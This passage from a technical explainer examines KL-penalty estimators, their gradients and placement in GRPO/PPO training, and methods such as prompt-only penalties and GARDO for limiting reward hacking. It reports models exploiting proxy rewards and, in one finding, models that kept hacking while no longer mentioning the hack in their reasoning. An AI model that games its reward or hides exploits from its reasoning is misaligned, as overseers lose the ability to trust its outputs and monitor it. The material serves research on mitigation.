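There is little evidence on whether the controller reduces hacking. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with a controller in which the reward began to drop partway through, because the policy had moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence, but both scores came from the reward model used in training, so they don't measure true quality. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used a controller and still discarded runs that ended at a KL divergence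 above 20, reporting that larger values were associated with repetitive reward hacking.

If true reward depends only on the divergence reached, as in Gao and colleagues' sweep, a controller and a fixed $\beta$ that end at the same divergence should give equally good policies. The controller's advantage would then be that it makes the final divergence easier to predict. Lambert notes that TRL, a widely used training library, has since removed its controller, and that most developers have returned to a small fixed $\beta$ or no penalty.

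### Three estimates from one token

Computing the exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from the tokens the policy samples. Let $u$ be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The three common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

In the two-response example from the first section, now with A and B as the only two tokens, the reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the policy gives each 0.5, and the true divergence is 0.51 nats. If the policy samples B, then $u = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, so $k_1 = 1.61$, $k_2 = 1.30$ and $k_3 = 0.2 - 1 + 1.61 = 0.81$. If it samples A, then $u = 1.8$, so $k_1 = -0.59$, $k_2 = 0.17$ and $k_3 = 0.21$.

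Averaged over the two tokens, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both equal the true 0.51 nats, while $k_2$ gives 0.73. The $k_3$ estimate also varies less between tokens than $k_1$ and is never negative. These properties are useful for monitoring, and GRPO's designers cited them when they chose $k_3$ for the penalty itself. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong gradient.

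### Right value, wrong gradient

The policy affects the KL divergence through the probabilities inside the logarithm and through how often it samples each token, and the correct gradient is the sum of both effects. When developers add a KL estimator to the loss, the software differentiates the estimate for the sampled token, which captures only the first effect. When they subtract the estimator from the reward, training treats the estimate as a fixed score and changes only how often the policy samples that token, which captures only the second.

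When $k_1$ is in the loss, its gradient pushes down the probability of whichever token the policy sampled. Because probabilities must sum to 1, these pushes average to zero, so $k_1$ only adds noise in the loss, though it is correct in the reward. For $k_2$, the derivative of the squared logarithm is exactly the term that $k_1$ contributes through the reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss are equivalent when the responses come from the current policy.

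The table gives the average gradient in the two-token example, measured as the change in the penalty per unit rise in B's log-odds. The correct value is 0.55.

| Estimator | Average value (nats) | Gradient if in the loss | Gradient if in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.51 | 0 | 0.55 |
| $k_2$ | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| $k_3$ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

GRPO uses $k_3$ in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that, for a single choice, this minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. They call this a bug and the resulting regularization incidental.

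The direction of the KL penalty affects how well it prevents reward hacking. A correct penalty pulls a sampled token's probability back toward the reference with strength $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, while GRPO's penalty, which uses $k_3$ in the loss, pulls with strength $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which never exceeds 1. If an exploit token has become 1,000 times more probable than under the reference, the strengths are 6.9 and 0.999. GRPO's penalty mostly discourages the policy from abandoning the reference's usual responses, and does much less to stop it from adding a rare one.

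Tang and Munos also give the best policy under this reversed penalty, $\pi(y) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. We can apply it to the earlier three-response example, in which the reference gives the exploit 1% of the time:

| $\beta$ | Exploit's share, intended penalty | Exploit's share, reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
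| 2 | 4% | 26% |
| 1 | 12% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 89% |

At $\beta = 1$, mean true reward is 0.36 with the intended penalty and −0.47 with the reversed one, compared with 0.29 for the reference. Researchers using different forms of the penalty could therefore disagree about whether a penalty of this strength helps. At $\beta = 0.3$, however, the reversed penalty retains more of the reference's other responses, so it isn't always worse. The calculation treats each response as a single choice and assumes that training finds the optimum.

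### What the estimators do in training

In practice, the two directions may hardly differ while the policy stays near the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at several values of $\beta$, and found that $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each level of divergence. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model purely by minimizing KL, so it started far from its reference. Here $k_3$ in the loss barely reduced the divergence, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily.

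*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$, each in the reward and in the loss, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, again with mathematics problems and a program checking the answers. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. It was often unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, and with $k_3$ in the reward it partly or completely collapsed at every $\beta$ tested.

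The formula may explain why $k_3$ in the reward is so harmful. If the policy makes a token ten times rarer than the reference does, $k_3$ is 6.7, so subtracting it from the reward makes the token rarer still. The corresponding $k_1$ is −2.3, so subtracting it raises the reward and makes the token more common again.

Putting $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than the other stable combination. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's accuracy was higher in relative terms by 6% on mathematics and by 19% on college science questions, which it had not trained on. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. A larger $\beta$ lowered accuracy with either combination, as we would expect when the checker is right and the penalty only limits how much the policy improves. In further runs, the responses came from policies several updates old. Training was unstable in these runs without a penalty, and both combinations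 stabilized it at $\beta = 0.005$.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model at $\beta = 0.5$. With $k_1$ in the loss, training went almost the same as with no penalty. With $k_2$ in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference than with $k_3$, and its rewards varied less. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that only $k_2$ worked for language models that generate text by diffusion, because $k_3$ produced occasional extreme spikes that derailed training.

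These results all concern stability and accuracy. The three-response calculation suggests that the estimator could greatly affect hacking, but confirming this would require runs with a reward the policy can exploit.

### Other effects of placement

Placement also determines whether reward normalization applies to the penalty, and this may matter more than the estimator. In the PPO-style setup that Liu and colleagues describe, developers subtract the penalty from the reward and then normalize the result, so normalization scales the reward and penalty together. GRPO normalizes only the reward, so the same $\beta$ can produce a much weaker penalty when a group's scores are similar.

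The form of the penalty also matters when a response starts normally and becomes strange later. In the loss, each token's penalty depends only on the probabilities at that position. Tang and Munos point out that this ignores the token's effect on everything after it. Suppose an ordinary opening word leads into a hack whose later tokens add 10 nats of divergence. A penalty in the reward can discourage the opening word too, because it counts the divergence that follows, while a penalty in the loss acts only on the later tokens. In the imitation experiment, methods that accounted for later tokens reduced the divergence faster.

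Correcting the penalty takes only a small code change. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$, so that the logged number and the update are both correct when responses come from the current policy. For older responses, every version also needs a correction for how much the policy has changed since they were generated. Yet *What Broke & Why* (2026) says nearly every GRPO implementation still uses $k_3$ in the loss. Readers need to know the estimator and its placement to tell what a stated $\beta$ did, and the paper advises researchers to report both.

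### Penalizing only the prompt

Researchers have measured hacking or true reward directly for some other choices. Laidlaw and colleagues did so for chi-squared and occupancy penalties, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* did so for reference resets and gradient regularization, with gains on some tasks in each case. Cohen and colleagues' cautious reference is still only a proposal for language models.

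The largest reported reduction in hacking comes from changing which tokens the penalty covers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (ICML 2026) applies the penalty to the prompt tokens and not to the response. A language model predicts the next token at every position in the prompt, even though those tokens are already known. Reinforcement learning normally doesn't use these predictions, but this method adds a KL penalty for their divergence from the reference's predictions.

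On three tasks where standard training led to hack rates of up to 100%, this penalty kept them below 3% without any change to the reward or the environment. True accuracy was as good or better.

Constraining a model's predictions about the fixed text of the prompt also affects what it writes afterward, because the same weights process the prompt and produce the response, and the response depends on the internal activations that the prompt creates. The researchers suggest that a model learns to hack partly by coming to represent the task differently as it reads. When they swapped prompt activations between models, they could transfer hacking from one to another or reduce it. They also steered models by altering their activations directly, and doing this at the prompt gave a better combination of hack rate and accuracy than doing it in the response.

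Unlike the penalty in the RLHF objective, this one applies only to the model's predictions on the prompt. A policy could keep those predictions unchanged and make an exploit a million times more probable in its responses without being penalized. The bounds behind the trust-region account therefore don't apply, and neither does the formula for the best penalized policy. If the method works, it is because gradient descent tends to learn hacks through changes that also affect predictions on the prompt. With longer training or a larger model, the policy might learn hacks that leave those predictions unchanged.

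The method has two practical advantages. The policy doesn't generate the prompt, so if the software compares full next-token distributions, differentiating the divergence gives the correct gradient and there is no need to choose among $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$. Leaving the response unpenalized also removes an incentive to omit hacks from the reasoning. UK AISI's researchers found that models trained with ordinary penalties kept hacking but stopped describing the hack in their reasoning.

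The paper's abstract compares the method with "standard training" without specifying whether that included an ordinary KL penalty. The figures are strong evidence that a prompt penalty can prevent hacking on those tasks, but they don't show that it works better than a well-tuned penalty on responses.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

*GARDO* applies the penalty only to selected outputs when training image generators, whose proxy rewards are easy to exploit. A model rewarded for rendering legible text, for example, learns to produce noisy images with blurred backgrounds. The paper argues that only images with misleadingly high scores need a penalty, and that penalizing the rest just slows learning.

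To find those images, GARDO ranks each batch with the proxy and with two other reward models not used in the reward. An image's suspicion score is the share of the batch it beats on the proxy, minus the average share it beats on the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 20% on the other models has a score of $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$. Another image, with shares of 95%, 90% and 80%, scores 0.10. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the highest scores, so it would probably apply to the first image but not the second.

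The full method also resets the reference when the divergence passes a threshold or after a set number of steps, and it increases the advantage of good images that differ from others in their group. The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two proxies, one for rendering text and one for composition, such as drawing the right number of objects. The table also shows scores from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

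| Training | Text proxy | HPSv3 | Composition proxy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty and resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO clearly reduced hacking compared with no penalty, while reaching about the same proxy score. But applying the ordinary penalty to every image gave the highest HPSv3 score in both tasks. GARDO's selective penalty mostly adds speed, as the policy learned the rewarded skill in fewer steps but with some loss of image quality. On the composition task, full GARDO ended below the starting model on HPSv3. If HPSv3 stood for true reward, this would count as hacking under the paper's definition. Longer training on the text task raised the proxy to 0.96 and lowered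 HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which images to penalize. The selective runs used a larger $\beta$ than the uniform run (0.04 against 0.01) and also reset the reference. Without the diversity bonus, the selective runs scored below the starting model on HPSv3 in both tasks, so much of the recovered quality came from that bonus. Two of the paper's four other quality measures are weaker evidence than HPSv3 because the same models choose which images to penalize.

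The same experiments provide some evidence on normalization. The unpenalized runs in the table leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the division, HPSv3 scores were lower, at 8.11 on the text task and 6.73 on composition. The researchers explain that reward models often give similar images nearly equal scores, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns meaningless differences into large advantages.

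GARDO's main limitation, according to the paper, is that it depends on other reward models whose mistakes differ from the proxy's. If a developer adapted it to text and all the reward models favored long answers, a padded answer would rank highly on all of them, so its suspicion score would be close to zero and the penalty would not apply.
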